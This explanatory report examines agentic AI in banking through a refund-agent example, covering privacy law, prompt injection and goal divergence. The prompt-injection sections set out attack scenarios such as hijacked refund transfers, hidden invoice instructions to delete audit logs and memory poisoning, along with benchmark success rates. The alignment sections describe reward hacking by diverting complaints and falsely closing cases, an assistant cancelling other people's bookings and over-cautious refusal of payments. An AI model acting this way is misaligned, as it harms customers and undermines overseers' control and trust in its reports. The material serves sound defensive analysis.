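When the case closes, the agent writes a note to memory. "This shop's refunds usually take three days" is useful later and identifies no customer. "Customer in hospital, claim late, paid" contains health information, and the agent may retrieve it while working on someone else's dispute. The AEPD discusses a very similar case, in which a customer-service agent stores past complaints to improve its future answers, and questions whether the agent needs the past customers' personal data to do so. The authority describes memory with separate compartments for the organisation, each type of work, each case and each user. The note about refund times could then go into a shared compartment, while the note about the hospital would stay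 in the compartment for that case.

Logs also hold much of the same material, and a different group of employees can usually read them. The risk is that the bank reuses the logs for another purpose, for example if its engineers later tune a model on them without considering whether customers would expect it.

Other agents may receive the case too. The fraud system needs the shop, the amount and the date. If the refund agent forwards the whole record because that is easier, the fraud system also holds a health fact it has no use for, and any agent that reads the fraud file can pass that fact on. The ICO adds that information an agent has made up can spread the same way, which makes it harder for the firm to keep its records accurate.

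Finally, the agent's letter to the customer can disclose private information even if it is polite, accurate and correctly addressed. For example, "We were sorry to hear about your stay in hospital" would reveal the stay to her husband if he opened the letter and didn't already know.

### Why open-ended tasks and lasting memory strain the rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has its own version. The principles in Article 5 apply to all personal data, whether a clerk or an agent handles it. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks regulation, France's data-protection authority examined how these principles apply to agents. It found in a July note that lasting memory and access to outside data may affect several of the principles, including limits on purpose, quantity and storage.

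Purpose limitation requires a firm to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. An agent makes this rule harder to follow because it chooses its own steps, so the bank doesn't know in advance exactly what data it will use. The bank could declare a purpose so wide that nothing falls outside it, which the ICO names as a risk. For example, "improving customer outcomes" would let the agent use the clinic note, whereas "settling disputed payments" would limit what it may do with a statement. Legal 500 reports that the regulator has made a more practical suggestion, to register each agent to an owner with a set purpose and permissions.

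The AEPD says that if an agent replaces an employee and queries the same services, the result is the same data processing. That seems right about reading, provided the agent reads the same records, since a clerk also decides which ones to open. It seems less right about keeping, because a clerk who glances at a statement soon forgets most of it, while the agent's software may store every line in several places until someone deletes it.

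Data minimisation requires that data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. According to the ICO, firms should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted favoured narrow access that widens once the agent has performed well, while others argued that more context helps it learn and perform better. The Financial Stability Board asks for data that is accurate, complete, reliable and secure, and the need for completeness can be another reason to widen access.

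An agent that can see only the disputed payment will miss the shop's refund and pay the customer twice, so its access is too narrow to be "adequate" for its purpose. The bank can work out much of what the agent needs by running the same past disputes twice, once with a full year's statement and once with only the payments to and from the shop. If the decisions are equally accurate, the rest of the statement was not necessary.

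Storage limitation means keeping data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purpose requires. An agent's notes on a dispute stay in its memory after the dispute ends unless something deletes them. At one note per case, the refund agent writes 500,000 notes in 250 working days. According to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, also says that memory lasting beyond a task raises the risk of unexpected retention and use. The AEPD recommends strict deletion dates for each category of data and each component, and automatic expiry of entries that nobody uses.

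The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted in certain circumstances. A bank can refuse, for example, to delete payment records that the law requires it to keep, but that would not justify keeping the sentence about the hospital in an agent's memory. To remove it, the bank may have to search the case record, the memory, the logs and the fraud system, then ask the supplier and the shop to check theirs. If every stored entry carries the case number, most of this is a simple search. Deletion is harder when the agent has merged fifty notes into a summary, because the summary remains after the originals are deleted and may still describe her. The ICO says that fixing this can range from resetting some preferences to making more fundamental changes to a model.

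Customers can use these rights only if they know what is happening to their data. An agent's sources and recipients can change each time it runs, and Legal 500 reports that the ICO questions whether a general explanation at the start is enough. ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* says the Irish regulator has dealt with five organisations about launches of agents in the EU. The common theme so far was a continuing lack of clarity about how the AI uses personal data.

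### Full logs and little data

A bank needs logs to find out why a refund went wrong, but each log is another store of personal data. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, lists both traceable logs and data minimisation among the ICO's requirements. The AEPD treats a log as a safeguard when it lets the firm trace actions and deter abuse, but as a risk when it becomes a means of surveillance, leaks, or is used for another purpose.

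Part of this conflict comes from careless design. A log that saves the full text at every step contains the same bank statement 37 times. Saving only what each step added would keep one copy and still give an investigator the same information.

Beyond that, how much to log depends on which failure the bank wants to detect. A bare list of tool calls, with no customer data beyond a case number, is enough to reveal a skipped lookup but not a misread record. To see that the agent mistook the shop's refund for a second purchase, the investigator needs the two £300 lines as the agent received them. The log could point to those lines in the payment system instead of copying them, but records change, and the pointer would then lead to something the agent never saw. A digital fingerprint of the original text would reveal the change but not recover the text.

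Firms have less reason to keep the agent's written reasoning for long. It often repeats personal details, and Reed and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of its own decision is not necessarily true. The reasoning can still give an investigator a lead, so deleting it immediately would be too strict.

A reasonable compromise is to keep everything for a short time, then only the list of actions, the amounts and the rule the agent applied. If the bank deletes the full text after six months, a customer who complains in the eighth month will get a poorer answer than one who complains in the second, so the bank should set the deletion date by looking at when complaints usually arrive. It can also replace names with codes, as the AEPD suggests for log files, and store the key that links codes to names elsewhere.

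### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or a similarly significant effect. Exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, come with safeguards. The AEPD lists as signs of a significant effect that it changes a person's circumstances or choices, lasts, or excludes them from something.

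A refused £300 refund may or may not qualify, because some customers would only be annoyed while others would be unable to pay their rent. If the law entitles the customer to the money, a refusal arguably has a legal effect whatever the amount. Closing an account because the customer disputes too many payments would qualify much more clearly. A bank that refuses refunds automatically would be unwise to assume that refusals of small sums don't qualify.

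The UK's rules on automated decisions have moved away from the EU's. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, a law firm's note, reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed certain restrictions. The ICO still expects firms to tell people about important automated decisions, let them object and give them access to a human. If the refund agent refuses 400 claims a day and one customer in ten contests the refusal, staff will spend more than 13 hours a day on reviews that take 20 minutes each.

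### US law and banking confidentiality

In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial firms to keep customer records secure and confidential through administrative, technical and physical safeguards. These must also protect against unauthorised access or use that could cause a customer substantial harm or inconvenience. The Act also restricts sharing customer information with unaffiliated companies unless the customer has had notice and a chance to opt out, with exceptions for companies that provide services to the firm. It clearly addresses cases where an agent opens a stranger's account or posts her purchases to someone else. It applies less clearly to the clinic note, because the agent had valid access and nothing left the bank. The GDPR's rule on purpose addresses that case more directly.

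Banks in England also owe a duty of confidentiality that is much older than data-protection law. In *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924), a bank manager telephoned a customer's employer to get the customer's address. The manager mentioned that the account was overdrawn and that the customer seemed to be betting, which the bank had inferred from a cheque that ended up with a bookmaker. The customer lost his job. The Court of Appeal held that a bank's contract with its customer includes a duty not to disclose the customer's affairs unless the law compels disclosure, the public interest or the bank's own interests require it, or the customer agrees.

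A refund agent could repeat the manager's mistake in a message to a shop. But the duty concerns disclosure, so it gives little guidance on whether the bank may infer that a customer bets and act on that privately.

### Signs of illness or gambling

Suppose the agent opens a statement to check on the table and finds thirty increasingly large payments to betting sites in a month, along with a missed rent payment. Or it finds payments to a cancer clinic and a pharmacy, and a sudden fall in income. The bank could offer the customer a block on gambling payments, or more time to repay a loan.

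The first argument for using what the agent has found is that it might let the bank help the customer before she comes to harm. The DRCF notes that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms, expects firms that use agents to show they are acting to deliver good outcomes. If the customer loses her home, a bank whose software had detected the warning signs and discarded them would look negligent. A good clerk who noticed the same pattern would probably mention it to a colleague who supports vulnerable customers. UK law also narrowly permits the use of health data to protect the finances of someone whose illness makes her less able to protect them herself, if the bank cannot reasonably obtain her consent.

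However, the customer asked only about a table. She did not expect the bank to examine her life, and she might not dispute the payment if she knew it would. Illness is special category data, and so is a gambling addiction if the agent infers one, though the bets alone are not. If an agent might infer such things, the ICO expects the firm to have a specific legal ground and to tell people about the possibility. Alternatively, the firm can set technical limits on the inference. Once the agent's memory records the customer as a gambler, the agent may also discount her next dispute, or a lending system may use the note to cut her credit.

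The agent's flags will also often be wrong. If 2% of the 2,000 customers it deals with in a day have a serious gambling problem, and it flags 80% of them and 3% of everyone else, it will flag 32 people with a problem and 59 without one. About two in three flags will be mistaken. Some of those 59 customers will share an account with someone who bets on football, and others may be paying a clinic to treat their mother.

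A bank has strong reason to help customers in difficulty, but the refund agent doesn't have to be the one to do it. The bank can set up a separate service with its own declared purpose and legal basis, test how often it is wrong, and have a trained person contact the customers it identifies. That service would also reach customers who never dispute a payment. The refund agent can then use the narrow lookup tool and never see the betting payments. However, if the bank builds the narrow tool and postpones the support service, it will help nobody.

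If the customer raises the matter herself, however, for example by writing that she has gambled away the rent, the agent should refer her message to a person, immediately if she seems to be in danger. She has chosen to tell the bank, and the referral needs to include only what she wrote.

### Measuring accidental disclosure

The ICO describes these failures as risks but does not say how often they occur. A bank can measure how often its own agent fails before deploying it. The bank could copy 300 past disputes, remove the real customers' details, and add one sensitive, irrelevant fact to each, such as treatment at an invented clinic with a distinctive name. The agent then settles the disputes while ordinary software records every tool call, note, letter and message to another agent. A program can search the records for the clinic's name, but a person also needs to read a sample, because a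 phrase like "your recent treatment" reveals the fact without naming the clinic.

The bank should count leaks in each place separately, since an agent may leak nothing in its letters but still save medical diagnoses to its memory. It should also score the agent's decisions, because an agent that refuses to open any records will leak nothing but won't settle any cases.

If the fact never leaks in 300 independent cases, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the refund agent, that is up to 20 disclosures a day. To show that the rate is below one a day, the bank would need about 6,000 cases without a leak. It can automate most of them and add them to the tests it reruns before an upgrade. Even then, the test covers only customers who are not trying to get the agent to disclose data, and a fraudster who wants someone else's data will write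 a very different message.

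## Outsiders who steer an agent through what it reads

The refund agent processes messages from people the bank knows little about. Most of these messages are harmless, but a few may contain a prompt injection, such as the fake note from the disputes team. Agents are vulnerable to this because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the bank's instructions from the material it is given to examine.

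### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Databases have a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never runs the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix doesn't work for language models.

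The model predicts what comes next from its whole running record, and nothing inside it marks which sentences are instructions and which are evidence. Suppliers train models to prioritise the firm's instructions, and the software around a model can label outside text. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but neither rules it out. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program that holds powers an attacker lacks and might use them on the attacker's behalf.

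Once the model can call tools, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In the refund agent's case, an attacker could pay out £5,000 at a time and read every account the agent's login can access.

The planted text can come from someone other than the customer. The agent also reads text written by outsiders, including shops' replies, attached invoices and the descriptions merchants put on card payments. An honest customer could forward an invoice without knowing that it contains planted text.

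### Examples from banks and insurers

The European Financial Services Round Table (EFR) paper *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), written by security specialists from leading European banks and insurers, describes several scenarios from industry workshops. In one, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent with a refund tool into sending a large transfer to an outside account. In another, an invoice contains hidden instructions to delete the audit logs after processing. In a third, a competitor hides text on a public website to make an insurer's market-analysis agent report distorted conclusions. None of these is a reported incident, and according to the paper, the likelihood of such risks is hard to assess at this stage.

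The paper also covers memory poisoning, which means getting false or malicious information into an agent's memory. Suppose a customer's message leads the refund agent to store a note that a certain shop never gives refunds. Weeks later, an accomplice disputes a payment to that shop, and the agent relies on the note instead of checking. Anyone who investigates the dispute will find an ordinary message from the accomplice, because the attack was in the earlier customer's message. If other agents read the same memory, the note can mislead them too.

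EFR recommends that firms label each memory entry with its source and let only trusted sources write the entries that decisions depend on. Under that rule, the refund agent could store the customer's statement as her claim, but only payment data could establish whether the shop gives refunds.

### Three conditions for theft

An outsider can steal money or data through an agent only if the agent has access to the money or data, reads text from outsiders that can steer it, and can act or send something out. Without the third condition, planted text may still distort the agent's work, but it cannot move the money or data.

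If an employee believes the report from the insurer's market-analysis agent, the hidden text can cause other kinds of harm even when the agent holds no confidential data and has no power to act.

An agent usually needs different tools to access data and to send it, such as one that opens statements and another that writes letters. A single payment tool lets an agent both access money and send it, so any agent that can pay and also reads outsiders' text meets all three conditions. Ways to send data are also easy to overlook. Besides its letters and its questions to shops, the refund agent could include private data in the reference line of a payment.

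The refund agent must read customers' messages to do its job, so the bank has to limit what the agent can access and do.

### How this differs from misalignment and ordinary fraud

A hijacked agent counts as an alignment risk, but its goal comes from an outsider and lasts only while the planted text remains in the agent's record or memory. The bank can test for hijacking by rerunning the case without that text. A hijacked agent should then behave normally, but an agent that skips the shop lookup because of how the bank scored it will skip it again.

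A customer who falsely tells an agent that her table never arrived is committing ordinary fraud, and could try the same lie on a clerk. Prompt injection also confuses the agent about who is giving the orders. Few clerks would mistake a sentence in a customer's letter for an order from their manager, although clerks do fall for callers who pretend to be from head office.

Attackers can also practise on an agent more easily than on a clerk. A clerk would remember someone who tried a dozen stories in a week, but an agent starts each case afresh unless the bank's software keeps track. Wording that works on one copy of the agent is also likely to work on the others. But practice leaves traces, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign that someone is refining an attack.

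### Attack success in tests

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, remains the usual test for banking. Its agent is a personal banking assistant that pays bills and refunds contacts, and the attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the banking part pairs 16 ordinary tasks with 9 attacker goals, for a total of 144 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

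In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran each of these cases once. With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 43.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and in 27.8% against the newer Qwen3.6-35B.

Some 2026 models do much better. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two of them on 20 of the pairs with a well-known fixed attack, and the attack failed every time. Zero successes out of 20 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. A model can also score zero for reasons other than resistance to the attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero under AgentDojo's default instructions, but the records showed that it often held back from financial actions with incomplete details. It might have held back from some legitimate payments for the same reason.

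*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for finance, with 31 simulated workflows in areas such as lending, insurance and payments. The workflows contain 107 weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations, and the researchers attacked each one with eight techniques. The attacks arrive as user requests, and half are jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, so the results cover more than hidden instructions.

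Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can make several attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 withstood 93% of individual attacks, but at least one technique succeeded against 26% of the weaknesses tested. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) report the same pattern in general tests by the security firm Gray Swan.

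| Test | Model, with no added defence reported | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking (Hempel and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | Not tested |
| AgentDojo banking (*aiAuthZ*) | Two 2026 models | 0 of 20 each | Not tested |
| FinVault (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% (eight techniques) |
| FinVault (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% (eight techniques) |
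| Gray Swan, general (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63% (100) |
| Gray Swan, general (Schneier on Security) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) |

If each attempt to attack Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured figure is 63%, so repeated attacks seem to succeed easily in some situations and fail in others, and an attacker needs to find only one situation where they succeed.

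Attack success also varies with the type of work. In FinVault, credit and lending had the lowest attack success rate, or came within about a percentage point of it, for all ten models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to explicit numerical thresholds, which leave less room for persuasion. They call insurance the most exposed area, and Qwen3-Max failed there in 65.2% of attacks, but the two Claude models failed most often in compliance and anti-money-laundering work.

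### Whether better models will solve the problem

Models have quickly become better at resisting these attacks. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser within Anthropic's own software. If the trend continues, attacks could succeed against agents less often than fraud succeeds against clerks.

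Some suppliers have made less progress, however. Schneier on Security reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor. More capable models are also not always safer. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Hempel and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time against Qwen3.5-27B and 37.5% against the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. This may be because a more capable model is also better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

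A good score may also apply only to the route of attack the testers chose. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of placing the same malicious text in a tool's output and in the description the model reads to learn what the tool does. Averaged over AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. A bank that connects its agent to another company's tools is exposed to attack through both routes.

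TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a similar contrast in OpenAI's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which the user tried to override its instructions, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that a tool supplied. A customer's message to the refund agent could belong to either group, depending on how the bank's software passes it to the model. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board asks firms to include AI-related cyber scenarios in their tests. The scenarios should cover every route by which outsiders' text reaches the agent.

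Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for the refund agent. At 0.2% per attempt, an attacker would succeed about once in 500 tries. But an attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it, and it may then succeed far more often than 0.2% of the time. Twenty accomplices using it to claim £5,000 each could take £100,000 before anyone investigated.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

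The bank can add defences around the model as well as improve the model itself. In Anthropic's tests of its browser agent, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 alone and 8.0% of the time against the stronger Opus 4.5 alone. Improved safeguards cut the rate for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9%, a larger reduction than switching to Opus 4.5.

Hempel and colleagues compared several defences for GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also counted how many of the user's tasks the agent completed while under attack, because a defence that stops all attacks is of little use if it also prevents the agent from doing its work.

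| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 83.3% |
| Marking outside text as data | 45.1% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 36.8% | 86.1% |
| Filter that detects planted text | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Progent (rules on which tools the agent may call) | 9.7% | 72.2% |
| CaMeL (separates planning from reading outside text) | 0% | 36.1% |
| KAIROS (checks actions before they take effect) | 0% | 82.6% |

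Wording alone achieved little. The filter blocked most attacks but also prevented most of the work. Filters did poorly in FinVault too. The best one, LLaMA Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30% of legitimate requests, which for the refund agent would be about 600 false alarms a day. EFR recommends removing instruction-like text from documents before an agent reads them. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly. Removing text that a human reader can't see is easier and probably worth doing.

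With KAIROS, a defence that Hempel and colleagues designed, the firm lists the sources it trusts, and software outside the agent checks where the details of each action came from. If the account number for a payment came from the bank's own records, the payment can go ahead. If it came from an attached letter, the software holds the payment for a second model or a person to decide on, while the agent carries on. The second model also reads outsiders' text, so attackers can target it too. In a different test, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8% of attacks adapted to KAIROS succeeded, compared with 52.4% with no defence. The attacks that succeeded against KAIROS involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on a document, which is close to what the refund agent does with a customer's letter.

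Checking the source of account numbers would stop someone from diverting a refund, but it might not stop a customer from getting one she isn't owed. If planted text causes the agent to skip checking whether the furniture shop has already refunded her, the £300 goes to her own account, and both the amount and the account match the bank's records. The payment tool needs to check for the shop's refund itself and reject the payment if it finds one.

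These limits can block legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ*, a list of approved payees reduced the share of normal tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a payment to a new payee. The refund agent can return money to the account that paid, so it rarely needs new payees, and the tighter limit blocks little of its legitimate work. EFR proposes a similar limit for its refund example, with fixed software that blocks any change of destination account and any amount above an approved threshold.

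The bank could go further and split the agent. David C relays a rule that a model handling someone's text should have no more power than that person. A customer can see her own account and make a claim, but she cannot approve her own refund. So one model could read her message and fill in a short form with the payment, the amount and a reason from a fixed list. A separate program that never receives her message would compare the form with the bank's records and decide whether to approve the refund. Planted text could still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but the customer could do the same by lying.

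Some claims would still depend on the customer's word. No record can prove that a table never arrived, and a program that sees only a form cannot judge whether her account is believable. The bank could send such claims to a person, or let a model read the letter and accept some risk that planted text will sway it. A better model reduces that risk, and if its tools are limited enough, the most an attacker can gain from each successful attack is a refund of a real payment.

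## Alignment risk: how an agent's goals diverge from the firm's

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when no outsider has planted anything in what it reads. This divergence can be defined by ranking all the ways the agent could handle its work in two orders. One order follows what the firm intends, such as settling disputes quickly and correctly. The other follows whatever measure best predicts the agent's choices. The agent's goal diverges from the firm's if the agent does well by its own measure but passes over behaviour that the firm would prefer and that the agent can produce.

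The condition about ability distinguishes divergence from incompetence. The agent that misread the shop's refund was incompetent, but the one that skipped the lookup was able to do it, so incompetence doesn't explain its failure. Incompetence can also hide divergence, because an agent that isn't capable enough to exploit a loophole will seem aligned until the bank upgrades its model.

"Goal" here means a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about what the agent wants. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Technical Report*, a study of simulated portfolio managers. They judged each agent's goal by the stocks it bought and sold, because a model's account of its own motives may be false.

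An SC Media commentary, *The API was built for applications*, describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let it cancel other members' places, and it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, moving him from fourth to third. The assistant did what he asked, so a search for failed tasks would not have found the problem. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns banks that when agents take unexpected actions like this to achieve an assigned goal, the actions can be difficult to spot in real time.

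An AI agent's goals can diverge from a financial firm's because of a badly chosen proxy measure, reward hacking, habits from training, drift over a long task, or a conflict between duties to the firm, the customer and the law.

### A badly chosen proxy measure

Suppose the bank scores its refund agent each day on the number of cases closed minus five times the number reopened. The penalty seems sensible because a customer who comes back has often received a bad decision. Suppose also that 20% of claims are invalid, and that valid and invalid claims both average £300.

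If the agent refunds everyone, it closes 2,000 cases and 1% of them reopen, perhaps because the amount was wrong. Its score is 2,000 − 5 × 20 = 1,900. If it investigates properly, it also closes 2,000 cases but refuses 400 invalid claims. Some of those customers object, so 4% of cases reopen and the score is 2,000 − 5 × 80 = 1,600. Refunding everyone therefore scores 300 points more, even though it pays out £120,000 a day on invalid claims.

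As with the skipped lookup, this can happen even if the agent never receives its score, because the bank may keep whichever version scores best.

Reopened cases may have been a good sign of mistakes when clerks investigated every claim. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here the bank uses the reopening rate as a target, and the rate stops indicating whether decisions are right. The share of invalid claims will probably rise once customers notice that everyone gets paid. If it reaches 40% of the same 2,000 cases, the waste doubles to £240,000 a day but the score stays at 1,900.

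### Which changes to the score help

To compare possible fixes, suppose that 1% of paid cases and 16% of correct refusals reopen. These rates reproduce the totals above. A payment is then worth 0.95 points on average, and a correct refusal only 0.2.

| Score | Refund everyone | Investigate properly | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,900 | 1,600 | Paying invalid claims |
| Ten points off per reopened case | 1,800 | 1,200 | Paying invalid claims, more strongly |
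| Five points off only if the customer was right to object | 1,900 | 1,920 | Investigating, but barely |
| Original, less one point per £300 paid | −100 | 0 | Refusing large valid claims |
| Original, less 50 points per wrong decision in 100 audited cases | 900 | 1,500 | Correct decisions |

A heavier penalty for reopened cases makes things worse, because proper investigation leads to more of them. Counting only justified objections removes that problem, assuming that every customer who comes back after a payment has a real complaint. But investigating then scores only 20 points more, and that lead disappears if it means closing 20 fewer cases a day. If the agent decides which objections are justified, it can also raise its score by judging them all unjustified.

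Deducting points for the money the agent pays out now makes proper investigation score better than refunding everyone, but another policy may score higher still. Suppose 40% of customers with valid claims come back if the agent refuses them, whatever the amount. The agent's best policy is then to refuse valid claims above £585 and pay invalid ones below £225, because it loses more points by paying a large valid claim than it expects to lose by refusing it, and fewer by paying a small invalid claim than by arguing with the customer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a possible example from a simulated business, in which the model, competing for profit, paid its customers $8.54 in refunds. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the amount customers were owed.

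The audit does best because it measures what the bank cares about. Staff decide 100 randomly chosen cases again, and the agent loses points for both wrong payments and wrong refusals. The table uses a 2% error rate for proper investigation. With one case in 20 audited, a wrong decision loses the agent 2.5 points on average, more than the 0.75 it gains by paying an invalid claim instead of refusing it. At 20 minutes a case, the audit takes about 33 hours of staff time a day, which costs far less than £120,000.

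The audit has weaknesses too. If staff rely on the agent's case notes, the score will reward persuasive notes, so staff need to start from the payment records. The agent also gains nothing from doing well at things the audit doesn't examine, such as writing clear letters or opening no more records than it needs.

### Reward hacking

When the agent refunds everyone, every entry behind its score is true, because the cases did close and few reopened. Reward hacking often goes further, so that the entries no longer mean what the bank thinks they mean.

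For example, suppose the agent investigates every claim properly, but its letters tell dissatisfied customers to open a new claim instead of replying. The 80 customers who would have reopened their cases now open 80 new ones, which the agent closes. Its score rises from 1,600 to 2,080, more than it would get by refunding everyone, although its decisions haven't changed. The bank can fix this by tracking each disputed payment instead of each case number. The bank might then find that the agent is marking unfinished cases as closed while it waits for a customer's reply.

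The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists reward hacking among the causes of erroneous actions and warns that such actions may appear only in live use. In tests of the refund agent, for example, simulated customers usually disappear when the test ends, so none of them comes back to complain and the bank doesn't see how the agent's letters affect the number of complaints.

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that reward hacking gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent can use them in the wrong order or pass the wrong result between them. With *T* tools, they assume at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 aspects, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 6 tools give at least 21 aspects and 12 tools give at least 78. A bank that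 tests two aspects per tool would then cover at most 57% of them with 6 tools and 31% with 12.

This is a good reason to hesitate before adding tools, but the bank's position is not as bad as it looks, because one check on whether the right customer received the right amount covers many combinations of tools. That check will miss anything that leaves the payment unchanged, such as a letter that diverts complaints.

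### Habits from training

Some of the behavior a foundation model learns in its supplier's training suits a chatbot better than a bank. Wang and Huang give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Suppliers often train models on people's ratings of answers. If the raters have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the training gives too much weight to pleasing the user.

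In a refund agent, this habit could mean giving confident or distressed customers the benefit of the doubt when the records don't support them. If the agent did so on half of the invalid claims, it would cost £60,000 a day. The bank can test for the habit by submitting the same claim, with the same records, in neutral, friendly and angry wording and checking that the decisions match. If they don't, a new score may not be enough to fix the problem, because the habit existed before the bank had any score.

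An agent's goals can also diverge from the firm's when conditions change. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI is especially likely to rank its objectives badly when its goals are abstract and high-level and it faces circumstances absent from its training data. Suppose a bank tells an agent that manages its cash to "keep the bank safe". In calm markets, the agent might hold a little more cash, which does no harm. In a panic, it could sell assets at any price to raise cash, which may protect the bank for a day but is probably not what its managers would choose. The argument is theoretical and hard to test before a crisis because crises are rare and differ from one another.

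### Drift over a long task

Goal drift occurs when an agent starts with the right goal but moves away from it during a task. Arike and colleagues told each of their simulated portfolio managers either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agents then received news stories and emails from investors and staff in favour of the other goal, but none ordered a change. The researchers measured how much less of the budget went into stocks that suited the assigned goal than in a run without this pressure.

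When the instructions stated the profit goal only briefly, the share fell by 51 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the agents that profit was their only goal reduced the drift significantly. These models date from 2024, and newer ones drift much less under the same pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test over 30 simulated quarters, and every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

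The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift from where GPT-4o-mini had stopped. In a variation with a planned change of goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests. Each experiment was run only ten times, and the takeovers in the main test all started from the same GPT-4o-mini record. A similar experiment in a simulated hospital suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Unclear instructions also explain some of the drift, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully once the instructions required the agent to reinvest existing holdings too.

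A bank could create the same conditions by switching models while cases are open, or by having a cheap model start each case and a stronger one finish the hard ones. If the cheap model has been paying claims without looking up the shop's refunds, the stronger model will read a record full of that behaviour. Giving the new model only the original instructions and the verified facts would be safer. An asset manager should also check what an agent still holds, because a list of its new trades could look perfect even if there is a problem with those holdings.

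### Conflicts between the firm, the customer and the law

An agent may also receive goals that are each reasonable but cannot all be met. Suppose a bank's rules reject fraud claims made more than 90 days after a payment, but the law gives customers longer, and a customer files a claim on day 100. If the agent follows the bank's rule, it denies her money she is owed, but if it pays her, it breaks its instructions. It should refer the case to a person, who can pay her and correct the rule.

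Under the original score, however, a referral earns nothing, because the agent has not closed the case. A payment earns 0.95 points and a correct refusal earns 0.2, so referral is the worst of the three. If the bank gives referrals a full point, the agent scores highest by referring every case, and 67 people again have to settle the disputes. It would be better to leave cases with a genuine conflict out of the score, and let the person who receives each one decide whether the conflict is genuine.

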